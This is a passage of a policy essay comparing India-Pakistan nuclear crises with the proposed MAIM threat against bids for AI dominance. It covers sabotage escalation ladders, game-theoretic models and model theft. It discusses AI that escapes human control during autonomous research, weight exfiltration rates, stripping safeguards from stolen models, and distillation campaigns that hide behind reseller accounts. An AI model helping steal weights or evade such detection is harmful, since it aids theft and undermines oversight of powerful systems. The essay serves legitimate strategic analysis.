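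The reasoning becomes clearer if we divide Pakistan's risk into two steps. Let *r* be the chance that India answers an incursion with a full-scale invasion, and *n* the chance that such an invasion leads to nuclear war. Pakistan loses *L* in a conventional defeat and a further *D* in a nuclear war, so its expected loss is

*r* × (*L* + *n* × *D*)

Suppose, again only for illustration, that the incursion is worth 10 to Pakistan after direct costs, *L* is 100 and *D* is 1,000. If *n* is 0.01, India has little to fear from invading and *r* might be 0.5. Pakistan's expected loss is then 55, more than the incursion is worth, so it does not attack. If *n* is 0.2, India hesitates and *r* might fall to 0.03. The expected loss is then only 9, so Pakistan goes ahead. Pakistan is bolder in the second case because India is much less likely to invade, while the overall chance of nuclear war, *r* × *n*,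 is about the same in both cases, at 0.005 and 0.006.

Kapur recognizes a limit to this effect. If even a small incursion were likely to bring immediate nuclear war, Pakistan would hold back too. In the example, a 5 percent chance of that would add 50 to the expected loss. His argument therefore requires a risk of nuclear war low enough to permit a small war but high enough to prevent a large one.

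The interviews date from 2004, and both officials had an interest in presenting the weapons as effective. Bhutto was also out of office during Kargil. Pakistan had fought for Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, before either country had nuclear weapons, so its dissatisfaction had been enough to start a war without them. The planners of 1999 were partly right to believe that they had a tactical advantage in the mountains, but wrong to expect support from foreign governments. Tellis, Fair and Medby, who studied both countries' views of the war, found that Pakistan had not anticipated how little other countries would tolerate its attempt to change the border.

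India's restraint is better evidence for Kapur, because a government certain that nuclear war could not happen would have had less reason to send its infantry up those slopes instead of attacking elsewhere along the border. It is harder to say which view the outcome supports. If nuclear escalation is out of the question, the stronger army should win a small war, and India did retake the peaks by bringing in more troops. If each side is gambling on nuclear risk, the side more willing to run that risk should have the advantage. Pakistan was willing to run enough risk to choose the battlefield and keep India from choosing another, but not enough to hold on once it was losing.

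The two explanations cannot both describe what Pakistani leaders were thinking, because those leaders could not have counted on India's fear of nuclear war while assuming that nobody feared it. Kapur's explanation seems to me more convincing in Pakistan's case, mainly because the other leaves the weaker state exposed to invasion.

For AI, Kapur's argument implies that a threat such as MAIM could embolden a trailing state unhappy with its position, and that a shaky threat might embolden it more than a firm one. Such a state could steal from the leader and rely on the leader's fear that any serious reprisal would set off sabotage on both sides. The threat gives the thief much extra protection only if the leader would otherwise have retaliated heavily, as India could have done, rather than with criminal charges and trade restrictions.

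### India's turn toward limited war

Indian leaders drew a different lesson from Kargil. Because the war had stayed small even though both countries had nuclear weapons, many came to regard Pakistan's nuclear threats as a bluff. George Fernandes, the defense minister during the war, told Kapur that a nuclear exchange might kill part of India's population but could wipe out Pakistan. General V.P. Malik, who had commanded the Indian army, said that "Kargil showed the way." He reasoned that if Pakistan could fight a limited war without nuclear escalation, so could India. This change fits the original form of the paradox well, since the stronger state became bolder as its leaders came to see nuclear war as less likely.

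In December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament. India massed about 500,000 troops along the border and the Line of Control, and demanded that Pakistan hand over 20 fugitives and close militant training camps. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's army chief during Kargil and by then its president, banned two militant groups, and fewer fighters crossed into Indian Kashmir for a time. In May 2002 gunmen killed 32 people at an army camp at Kaluchak. India still did not attack, and it began to withdraw its troops that October.

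*Nuclear Stability in South Asia* argues that nuclear weapons were critical in keeping the crises of 1999 and 2001–02 from becoming full-scale wars. Kapur agrees that nuclear risk mattered in 2002, but also points out that India had lost the element of surprise and did not want to anger the United States, which needed Pakistan for its war in Afghanistan.

Krepon worried about what each side learned from the standoff. Musharraf announced that Pakistan had "defeated an enemy without fighting a war", while Vajpayee said the mobilization had sent Pakistan a strong message. If both leaders thought they had won, neither had much reason to change his methods. Many Indian officers were furious that such a large mobilization had achieved so little, and parts of the military began planning for limited wars that India could actually fight.

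Krepon saw a history of misreading behind this. The outbreak of the Kargil War had surprised India, and its outcome had surprised Pakistan. He also doubted the reassuring view that brinkmanship in South Asia was a kind of ritual in which both governments expected Washington to restrain them. That view assumes that leaders control events and that the United States will always intervene in time.

Krepon's more specific warnings concerned Pakistan's bases. Pakistan kept its means of delivering nuclear weapons at a few sites that India could strike quickly. In a crisis it might move missiles and warheads to protect them, and foreign observers could mistake this for preparation to use them. He also thought that heavy losses to Pakistan's air force might cross a red line that nobody could predict with confidence.

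### Four days in May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist meadow near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and suspended the treaty under which the two countries share the waters of the Indus. Pakistan warned that it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war. The evidence India released was thin, according to the Stimson Center's early reconstruction of the conflict, *Four Days in May* (2025), but most outside governments accepted the accusation because Pakistan had long supported militant groups.

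Shortly after midnight on May 7, India struck nine sites that it linked to militants. Five were in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Two of the Punjab targets, in Muridke and Bahawalpur, were deeper in the province than any India had hit since the 1971 war. The weapons included French glide bombs and, for the first time against Pakistan, cruise missiles (the European SCALP-EG and the BrahMos, which India developed with Russia).

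An Indian spokesperson called the strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory", and India avoided Pakistani military targets. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft that night, probably with Chinese-made weapons. Pakistan claimed six, and the Stimson Center found evidence for up to four. Attacking Pakistan's air defenses first might have protected the planes, but it would have killed soldiers and made the operation look like the start of a larger war.

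The fighting could have stopped there, with both sides able to claim a success. Instead, Pakistan apparently sent drones against Indian cities and bases that night. India responded the next morning with attack drones aimed at air defense sites, and said it had acted "in the same domain, with the same intensity as Pakistan". But Pakistan had publicly denied sending any drones, so its public saw the Indian response as a new attack. Even Pakistanis who believed India may have thought the response disproportionate, since the Indian drones reached Lahore and Karachi, the country's two largest cities.

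During the Korean War, Moscow's denial that its pilots were flying let Washington avoid retaliating. In 2025, however, India openly accused Pakistan, and Pakistan's denial made India's response look unprovoked.

On May 8 Vice President J.D. Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day he phoned Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation. CNN reported that alarming intelligence had changed the administration's mind, but did not describe the intelligence. The Stimson Center suggests that the Americans may have seen Pakistan preparing to fire ballistic missiles, or some change in the readiness of its nuclear forces.

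On the night of May 9–10, India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases, hitting runways and other infrastructure. Pakistan launched short-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads, the first it had used against India, but did not use its Babur cruise missiles. War on the Rocks' *Pakistan's New Logic of Limited War May Not Keep War Limited* explains that all Baburs belong to the organization that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons, so other governments might have read any move to prepare one as a sign of imminent nuclear use.

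A ceasefire took effect on the afternoon of May 10, about 88 hours after the first strikes. President Trump announced it and took credit. India says that the two militaries arranged it directly, though the Stimson Center concludes that the United States played a major role in the final hours. Fewer than 200 people had died, more than 50 of them in shelling and gunfire near the Line of Control.

The Modern War Institute at West Point attributed the absence of nuclear war to the stability–instability paradox. That is reasonable, but the paradox covers different motives here. India struck cities in Punjab because its leaders believed they could do so without starting a nuclear war. If Pakistan supported the Pahalgam attackers, Kapur's account would suggest it expected India to fear nuclear war. That expectation would have been wrong, or at least out of date.

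Pakistan had threatened to use nuclear weapons against a wide range of attacks, but this did not prevent the strikes. Kapur expected India's new confidence to coincide with a calmer Pakistan, and in 2005 he could point to falling infiltration and peace talks. But attacks that India blamed on Pakistan-based groups later killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008 and 40 paramilitary police at Pulwama in 2019.

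### Whether the limits erode

Pearls and Irritations' *India–Pakistan conflict tests the limits of nuclear deterrence* argues that the two governments once tacitly agreed to keep their official military responses inside Kashmir, and that this limit has gradually worn away. The main crises since the nuclear tests support the argument, though the limit did not weaken at a steady pace.

| Crisis | What set it off | Farthest Indian attack |
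|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Pakistani troops occupy posts near Kargil | None beyond the Line of Control |
| 2001–02 | Gunmen attack India's parliament | None, despite the mobilization |
| 2008 | Gunmen kill 166 people in Mumbai | None |
| 2016 | Militants kill 19 soldiers at Uri | Raids just across the Line of Control |
| 2019 | A suicide bomber kills 40 paramilitary police at Pulwama | Air strike at Balakot, in Pakistan proper |
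| 2025 | Gunmen kill 26 people at Pahalgam | Missile strikes on cities in Punjab and on air bases |

Mumbai was the deadliest of these attacks on India, but India did not strike in response, so Indian governments have not simply responded in proportion to the harm. Each Indian strike since 2016 has gone farther than the last. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that using air power, once considered escalatory, had become normal. A limit is weaker after a state has crossed it without disaster, because both sides have seen that they can survive it.

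Distance is only one measure, however. Kargil killed at least five times as many people as the fighting of 2025, although India never crossed the Line of Control. In 2025 neither side tried to seize territory, and there is no evidence that either sent a piloted aircraft into the other's airspace, as India had done at Balakot. The Stimson Center attributes the caution in the air to each side's respect for the other's defenses. Longer-range missiles also let India hit Punjab without sending anyone there. Part of the erosion therefore comes from new weapons and might have happened even if leaders feared nuclear war as much as before. The strikes of 2025 were still limited compared with the wars of 1965 and 1971, when India's army invaded Pakistan.

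Analysts disagree about whether such conflicts are now under control. *Operation Sindoor's key lesson*, an Indian Express opinion article named after India's term for the strikes, praises India's control of escalation and calls Pakistan's nuclear signaling "increasingly formulaic, even fatigued". In The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff's porous account of Operation Sindoor*, Sushant Singh disputes the official Indian version and thinks its gaps expose the risk of nuclear escalation. The Islamabad think tank CISS (2026) describes the region's stability as "conditional rather than assured". A War on the Rocks article argues that Pakistan's military reforms since the conflict are contradictory, because weapons that make a limited war easier to control also make it more tempting to start one. The Stimson Center expects the losses of 2025 to induce some caution in the near term, but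 later crises to become more severe.

The six crises in the table all ended without nuclear war, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If each had carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear war, all six would still have ended without one about three times in four. Leaders who take each such ending as proof that the risk was negligible will lower their estimate of *p* too far. Rivals who wrongly think nuclear war is unlikely may fight more small wars, as the paradox predicts, but with a larger chance of disaster than they realize.

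India has since turned its conduct in 2025 into a stated policy. In Deshpande's (2026) interview *The political resolve was to do something big*, Anil Chauhan, the former chief of India's armed forces, discussed the decision to reject nuclear blackmail and treat terrorist attacks as acts of war. A declared red line may deter Pakistan from supporting militants, but it also makes it harder for an Indian government to hold back, as one did after Mumbai. Hindustan Times' *The thin red line* reports a feeling among Pakistani generals that Washington now favours them, which could encourage them to take another risk. The next crisis may also begin without either government choosing it. Krepon observed in 2004 that extremist groups in both countries would see a crisis as an opportunity, and a few gunmen could now start one because India treats terrorist attacks as acts of war.

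## The proposed threat against bids for AI dominance

India declared its red line on terrorism after firing missiles into Punjab, so Pakistan has some idea of how India might respond if it is crossed. No government is known to have declared a red line on AI dominance. The closest equivalent is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data.

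The statement in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would sabotage any "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" could be a forecast or a recommendation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, criticize the proposal for blurring the two, and a reader who defended it in the comments conceded that the paper could have been clearer. That reader takes the forecast to be that rivals can cripple each other's large AI projects and will have reasons to do so, and the recommendation to be that governments should keep the projects vulnerable as the technology changes. The distinction matters because the threat may already affect how states behave if it arises by itself, but not if governments still have to create it.

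### Why a bid would invite sabotage

The argument begins with the advantage a state might gain if it alone had superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry less about any particular weapon than about how quickly such a state could invent new ones. These might include missile defenses able to stop a retaliatory nuclear strike, which would end a rival's second-strike capability. A promise to use the AI peacefully would do little to reassure rivals such as Russia, which, in their example, would take no comfort from an American promise.

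The leading state might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a motive for sabotage whether or not the leader keeps control, so the argument does not depend on whether people can control a superintelligence, which is unsettled.

Rivals also have the means to carry out the threat. The most advanced AI systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, and they think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on research. A government that understood this would expect a bid to fail and would not make one.

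Several analysts doubt that a lead in AI would let one state dominate the others. Wildeford and Delaney noted in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model if it fell further back. They also think that states could protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep the ability to strike back. The political scientist James Fearon, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), expects mutual nuclear vulnerability to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. If he is right, a state that loses the race can still destroy the winner, so it has less reason to risk war by attacking a data center.

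Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become enormous if AI began to do its own research, and that governments cannot base their security on the hope that this won't happen. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, expects a slower transition. He thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so there would be no single moment when one side could impose its will.

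Governments' beliefs matter more here than which forecast is right. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that most Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. So far, neither government seems to feel the fear that would make the threat arise by itself.

### The escalation ladder and the red line

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rank the ways a state could interfere with a rival's project from mild to extreme.

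| Rung | What the state does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Its intelligence agencies gather details of the rival's AI project |
| Covert sabotage | Insiders or hackers tamper with model weights or training data, or quietly spoil a training run. The theft of model weights is also on this rung |
| Overt cyberattack | Hackers disable a data center's cooling system or a power plant nearby |
| Physical attack | It destroys data centers with missiles or other weapons |
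| Wider hostilities | It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use the lower rungs of the escalation ladder partly to show growing alarm, so that a rival has several chances to stop before anyone fires a missile. They also recommend inspections of data centers and talks to clarify where the limits lie. They think developers should avoid hardening projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. The original proposal also recommends that states build large data centers away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few civilians.

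The proposal's candidate red line is an intelligence recursion, defined as "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". Engineers already use AI to write code and run experiments. In a recursion, a large fleet of AI systems would design the next generation with very little human oversight. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has talked about AI-led research doing a decade's work in a year or even a month. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a recursion the most plausible way for a small lead to become decisive, and a plausible way to lose control of AI.

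David Abecassis objects to this line because he thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, so a rival would find out too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier line if the faster estimates proved right. Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch, so a country could approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

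Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Laws also rely on loose words such as "reasonable". Their argument is fair for deterrence in general, but Schelling thought tacit limits were most likely to hold when both sides could recognize them without discussion. "Fully autonomous" describes one end of a scale, so a laboratory where people still approved a few decisions a week could claim not to have reached it.

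### What the threat leaves unpunished

The threat is aimed at bids for dominance. It does not cover copying a rival's model, hiring its researchers, cutting off its chips or breaking into its networks, unless these actions bring the state close to superintelligence. Snyder saw a similar gap in massive retaliation, where the punishment was too large to be believable for a minor offense.

MAIM goes further by making some of these acts part of its enforcement. Espionage is the lowest rung on its escalation ladder, and the theft of model weights is the next. The reader who defended the proposal in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article called stealing weights "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap between the two states. A trailing government could use this reasoning, with some justification, to present a theft as preserving the balance, but the theft would also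 give it a better model to build on.

Export controls are harder to classify. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang discuss them under nonproliferation, a separate part of their strategy meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. But Hendrycks and Khoja mention fragile chip supply chains when they explain how easily states could disrupt each other's projects. A Chinese official who reads both could reasonably conclude that an American chip ban is already a mild form of sabotage, even if the US government describes it differently.

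The leading state has to worry about sabotage because it is likely to reach the red line first. A trailing state can steal and recruit for years without approaching the line. In this respect MAIM protects the trailing state, much as Kapur thought India's fear of nuclear war protected Pakistan.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks

Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack. Sabotage under MAIM has to come before the rival finishes its project, because afterward it may be too late. The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why this matters. In a simplified version of the nuclear half, a state that strikes first gains *V* with probability π and otherwise suffers retaliation that costs it *D*, while a state that waits keeps what it has. A first strike pays only if

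*V* > (1 − π) × *D* / π

Both sides are more careful when a war would be more terrible. If *D* is 1,000 and π is 0.5, the prize has to exceed 1,000. If the rival acquires a secure second strike and π falls to 0.1, the prize has to exceed 9,000.

In the AGI half of the model, the disaster is an AI that harms everyone, and it is just as likely if the rival builds the system. *D* therefore lowers the value of racing and of waiting by the same amount and does not affect the choice between them. The state that comes second also has no credible way to retaliate, since the winner dominates it in every field. MAIM is meant to give the second state a useful way to act before the race ends. But that state would have to act on a guess about what its rival is about to achieve, whereas a government that retaliates for a nuclear strike knows that the strike has happened.

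Mazarr concludes that MAIM inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction, which rested on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They describe MAIM as preemption, compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, and say that judging it by the standards of nuclear retaliation is unhelpful. This defense is reasonable, but it also means we can't assume that MAIM would have the side effects of nuclear deterrence.

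Sabotage would also do less damage than a nuclear war, which could destroy both societies. It would destroy a project, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild data centers or move the training elsewhere. Only wider hostilities, the top rung of the escalation ladder, approach what the superpowers feared. A trailing state with a modest project has even less to lose from an exchange of sabotage, so the same risk of escalation restrains it less.

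Theft and sabotage, which a victim may already have trouble telling apart, also share a rung on MAIM's ladder.

### Adding the shift to the decision rule

The basic decision rule leaves out any effect that a hostile act has on who wins at the top level. Stealing a model or banning chip sales can change which state reaches superintelligence first, so the rule needs another term, *s*, for what the shift is worth to the state that acts:

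*g* − *c* + *s* > *p* × *D*

Let *g* − *c* be 8 and *D* be 200, as in the earlier example, and let *p* be 0.1. The expected loss from escalation is 20, so without the shift the state holds back. Suppose that a stolen model raises the thief's chance of winning the race by two percentage points, and that winning is worth 1,000. Then *s* is 20, the left side rises to 28, and the state acts. The break-even value of *p* rises from 0.04 to 0.14. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a state could take risks over AI that it would not take over a distant civil war.

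The victim can do the same calculation, since it loses roughly what the thief gains. If this makes the victim more willing to retaliate and raises *p* from 0.1 to 0.15, the thief's expected loss rises to 30 and the thief is deterred. Secrecy then becomes valuable, because a victim that does not notice the theft cannot respond to it.

A MAIM threat that governments believe could lower both *p* and *s*. Suppose both governments become confident that nobody will attempt a bid, and therefore that nobody will mistake a theft for part of one. If *p* falls to 0.02, the expected loss is only 4, and even an act with no effect on the race becomes worthwhile, which is the stability–instability paradox. But winning the race is also worth less if sabotage would stop most bids. If it would stop three out of four, *s* falls from 20 to 5, and at the original *p* of 0.1 the state has 13 to gain against an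 expected loss of 20. An effective threat could therefore discourage lower-level acts by making the race less worth winning. A threat that governments only half believe may be the worst case, since winning would keep its value and each side would watch the other more nervously.

No published work seems to apply the stability–instability paradox by name to MAIM or a similar threat, so applying it here is an inference. The inference holds only if both governments believe a bid for dominance would bring sabotage and therefore feel safe from one. They must also expect a rival to tolerate lesser acts, and some fear of a fight over AI dominance must be restraining those acts now. The debate over MAIM bears on all of these conditions.

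### Whether the threat would be believed

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the first of RAND's critiques, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, or that its intelligence would be good enough to justify starting a war. Crippling a country's whole AI industry might mean hitting hundreds of sites, but Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind the few enormous data centers that train the most advanced models.

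Rehman and colleagues also argue that even a credible threat might fail, because a state loses its program whether it halts the program itself or rivals sabotage it. Suppose the program is worth 100 and rivals would sabotage four out of five bids. A state that halts loses all 100, while one that carries on loses 80 on average, even without counting the prize for succeeding, so the state carries on.

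This argument is weaker if the threat covers only a recursion, since a state could give that up and keep the rest of its program. Suppose it would lose 40 by holding back. Racing would still lose it 80 on average, with a one-in-five chance of winning, so racing is worthwhile only if dominance is worth more than 200 beyond the value of the program itself. Deterrence might work against a government with moderate ambitions and fail against one that thinks its survival depends on winning.

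Hendrycks and Khoja reply instead that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue, because attacks of increasing severity would show it how far its rivals were prepared to go. The threat would also push it toward less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. They doubt that any state would continue under this pressure. But if MAIM mainly slows a determined rival, neither side would feel safe at the top level, and the paradox, which assumes that safety, would not apply. States might still steal from each other, but out of fear of losing.

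The critics worry most that each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and end up in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that governments would consider preemption even without MAIM, and that MAIM would bring some order to it. Mazarr would rather have both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects while making their societies more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience.

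Nuclear weapons also complicate MAIM's threat. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which in their account left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as evidence that vague threats work, noting that no cyberattack has brought down the American power grid. If they are right, those warnings should also discourage attacks on power plants that supply data centers, and such attacks are on the third rung of MAIM's escalation ladder. That would leave states mostly with espionage and covert sabotage, the rungs closest to what they already do.

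### Spying, observation and attribution

MAIM requires each state to know roughly how close its rival is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can know this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Governments can count chips and data centers, but progress may come from better algorithms, which those counts would miss. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that it said had needed far less hardware than its American competitors' models. Breakthroughs may also come faster than intelligence agencies can report them, and a rival would have to monitor at least a dozen American laboratories that are developing advanced models, some at several sites.

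Misjudging a rival's AI projects could be disastrous in either direction. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages a project that was only meant to provide cloud computing across the country. The opposite error would be to miss a new model design and learn of it only after China had superintelligence. A government that fears the second error more than the first will tend to attack early, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack even earlier.

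Hendrycks and Khoja again answer that these problems would exist without MAIM, and they expect inspections and regular talks to reduce them. They say less about Arnold's further point that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its secrets to get ahead. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos without revealing how to build a missile, but a spy would probably have to see a laboratory's research to learn whether the laboratory is about to automate it. MAIM could therefore increase theft even if nobody felt any safer, by giving both governments a reason to put more spies inside each other's laboratories.

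Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis suggested that governments might not foresee the danger of a rival's superintelligence in time to consider drastic measures. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that people in intelligence "do not need much excuse to spy on rival AI development", and that cyber command needs little excuse to prepare attacks on data centers. Such work is their job even when the stakes are low. This is probably true, and it makes MAIM more feasible, since some of the preparations would happen without any new doctrine.

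The remark also weakens the paradox as an explanation. If agencies would spy on AI laboratories and prepare to attack data centers anyway, fear of a fight over AI dominance was not holding them back, so feeling safer would lead them to do little more of either. The remark is a problem for the ladder too. A state that finds an intruder in its laboratory is supposed to infer that its rival is alarmed, but it can't infer this if intruders are always there.

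Wildeford and Delaney object that cyberattacks are harder to attribute than missile strikes, because a hacker with advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need attribution. The saboteur already knows whose project it is trying to stop, and a developer that expects sabotage has reason to be cautious even if it could never prove who was responsible.

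That works for the top level. At the lower level, much of a state's hesitation comes from the risk of being identified. Suppose a victim would escalate in one in five cases if it knew who had stolen from it. If it can identify the thief half the time, the probability of escalation, *p*, is 0.1. If AI halves the chance of identification, *p* falls to 0.05, and a state that would have held back may go ahead. This could happen with or without MAIM.

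Hendrycks and Khoja's two replies are also in tension. Anonymous sabotage can slow a project, but it is a poor warning, because the victim may not know who is alarmed or may blame a software fault. A state that wants its sabotage to serve as a warning has to let the victim work out who was responsible, and then it risks retaliation.

### Root's sabotage game

Under MAIM, sabotage is a threatened punishment that states would rather not carry out. In Root's (2026) model, states sabotage each other without any such threat. His RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games, beginning with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that round, mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so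 both choose sabotage.

The following payoffs are illustrative and have the same structure. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from sabotage and 0 from cooperation. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

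The result is awkward for MAIM because a threat deters only if the state that complies can expect to escape punishment. In Root's first game, each country sabotages the other even if the other behaves well, so restraint offers no protection. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that the worst forms of sabotage are too dangerous to use routinely, which seems right for missile strikes but less certain for covert hacking that spoils a training run. The result also suggests that ordinary economic rivalry could produce hostile acts that an observer might later blame on MAIM.

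Root then adds "wonder weapons", decisive new arms that might follow from an AGI breakthrough. Suppose that in the illustrative game, a state that sabotages a cooperative rival also gets such a weapon first, which adds 5 to its own payoff and takes 5 from the rival's. The payoff that tempts a state to sabotage rises from 4 to 9, and the payoff for trusting a rival that sabotages falls from 0 to −5.

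Repeating a Prisoner's Dilemma often makes cooperation possible, because a player who cheats can expect to be punished later. Suppose each country cooperates until the other cheats, then sabotages the cheater forever. In the original game, cooperation holds if each country values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. With the weapon, that threshold rises to three-quarters. And if the weapon is decisive, there may be no next round in which to punish cheating. Something like this may explain why Root finds that repeated play makes the rivalry worse. In his account, the possibility of a preemptive strike makes it even less stable.

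His last extension, in contrast, includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that does not do what its makers intended. These could make cooperation on nonproliferation worthwhile. Suppose, for example, that both sides lose 2 whenever at least one of them turns to sabotage, because the race becomes more reckless. Sabotaging a cooperative rival then yields 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. If the rival sabotages, also sabotaging yields −1, while cooperating yields −2. Each country therefore wants to do whatever it expects the other to do.

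Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the race to superintelligence has always been one, because racing raises the risk of a great-power war and of losing control of the AI. At the lower level, a state in a Prisoner's Dilemma sabotages its rival even when it is sure of the rival's restraint, so better information does not help. In a trust dilemma, a state with that assurance has no reason to cheat, but a single theft can do lasting damage if the victim takes it as evidence that the restraint was never real.

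## Copying and stealing AI models

The damage a theft does to trust between two governments depends on what the thief took, whether the victim noticed, and whether a government was behind it. A company or state that wants a rival's AI can steal the finished model or the know-how for building one. It can also question the model through an ordinary account and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation.

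### What each method gives the taker

| Method | What the taker gets | What the taker still needs | What the victim can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing model weights | The model itself | Chips to run it | A break-in or a large transfer of data, if anyone is watching |
| Stealing trade secrets through an insider | Designs and methods | Engineers, chips, money and time | Very little, since the insider has permission to read the files |
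| Distillation | An imitation of some of the model's abilities | A decent model of its own and chips to train it | Every question asked, but not always who is asking |

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, retrain it for other purposes and remove its safeguards, without paying for the original training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. A gigabit connection can transfer that in a little over two hours, and a thief who used a hundredth of that speed to avoid attention would need about nine days. No theft of a leading American laboratory's weights by a foreign state seems to have become public, though one may have gone unnoticed or unadmitted. The best-known loss of weights was a leak in March 2023, when someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began giving it to approved researchers.

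A stolen model also falls behind as the victim releases better ones, but stolen methods may help the thief build several generations of models if it has the engineers and chips to use them.

Distillation imitates a model without taking its weights. The copier sends a large number of questions to the stronger model, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Laboratories do this legitimately with their own models, to make smaller and cheaper versions. For example, according to its paper on R1, the model that surprised Washington in January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to make much smaller models far better at mathematics.

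A laboratory could mistake a break-in to copy a model's weights for sabotage. It is unlikely to mistake distillation for sabotage, because a distiller only sends the model questions and collects its replies.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of distilling American models. OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect the outputs automatically (Reuters, in The News International). Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after R1 appeared.

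Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
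| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than one percent, although DeepSeek received most of the attention in Washington. DeepSeek's small share may still have mattered. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind completed answers, which is the material needed to teach a model to reason. DeepSeek also had Claude score answers against a marking scheme. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training favors the ones that score well, so a good grader can improve the model without writing any answers for it.

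Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers. The resellers spread requests across large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Each question looked harmless by itself, but Anthropic says it recognized the campaigns by their volume, repetition and narrow focus.

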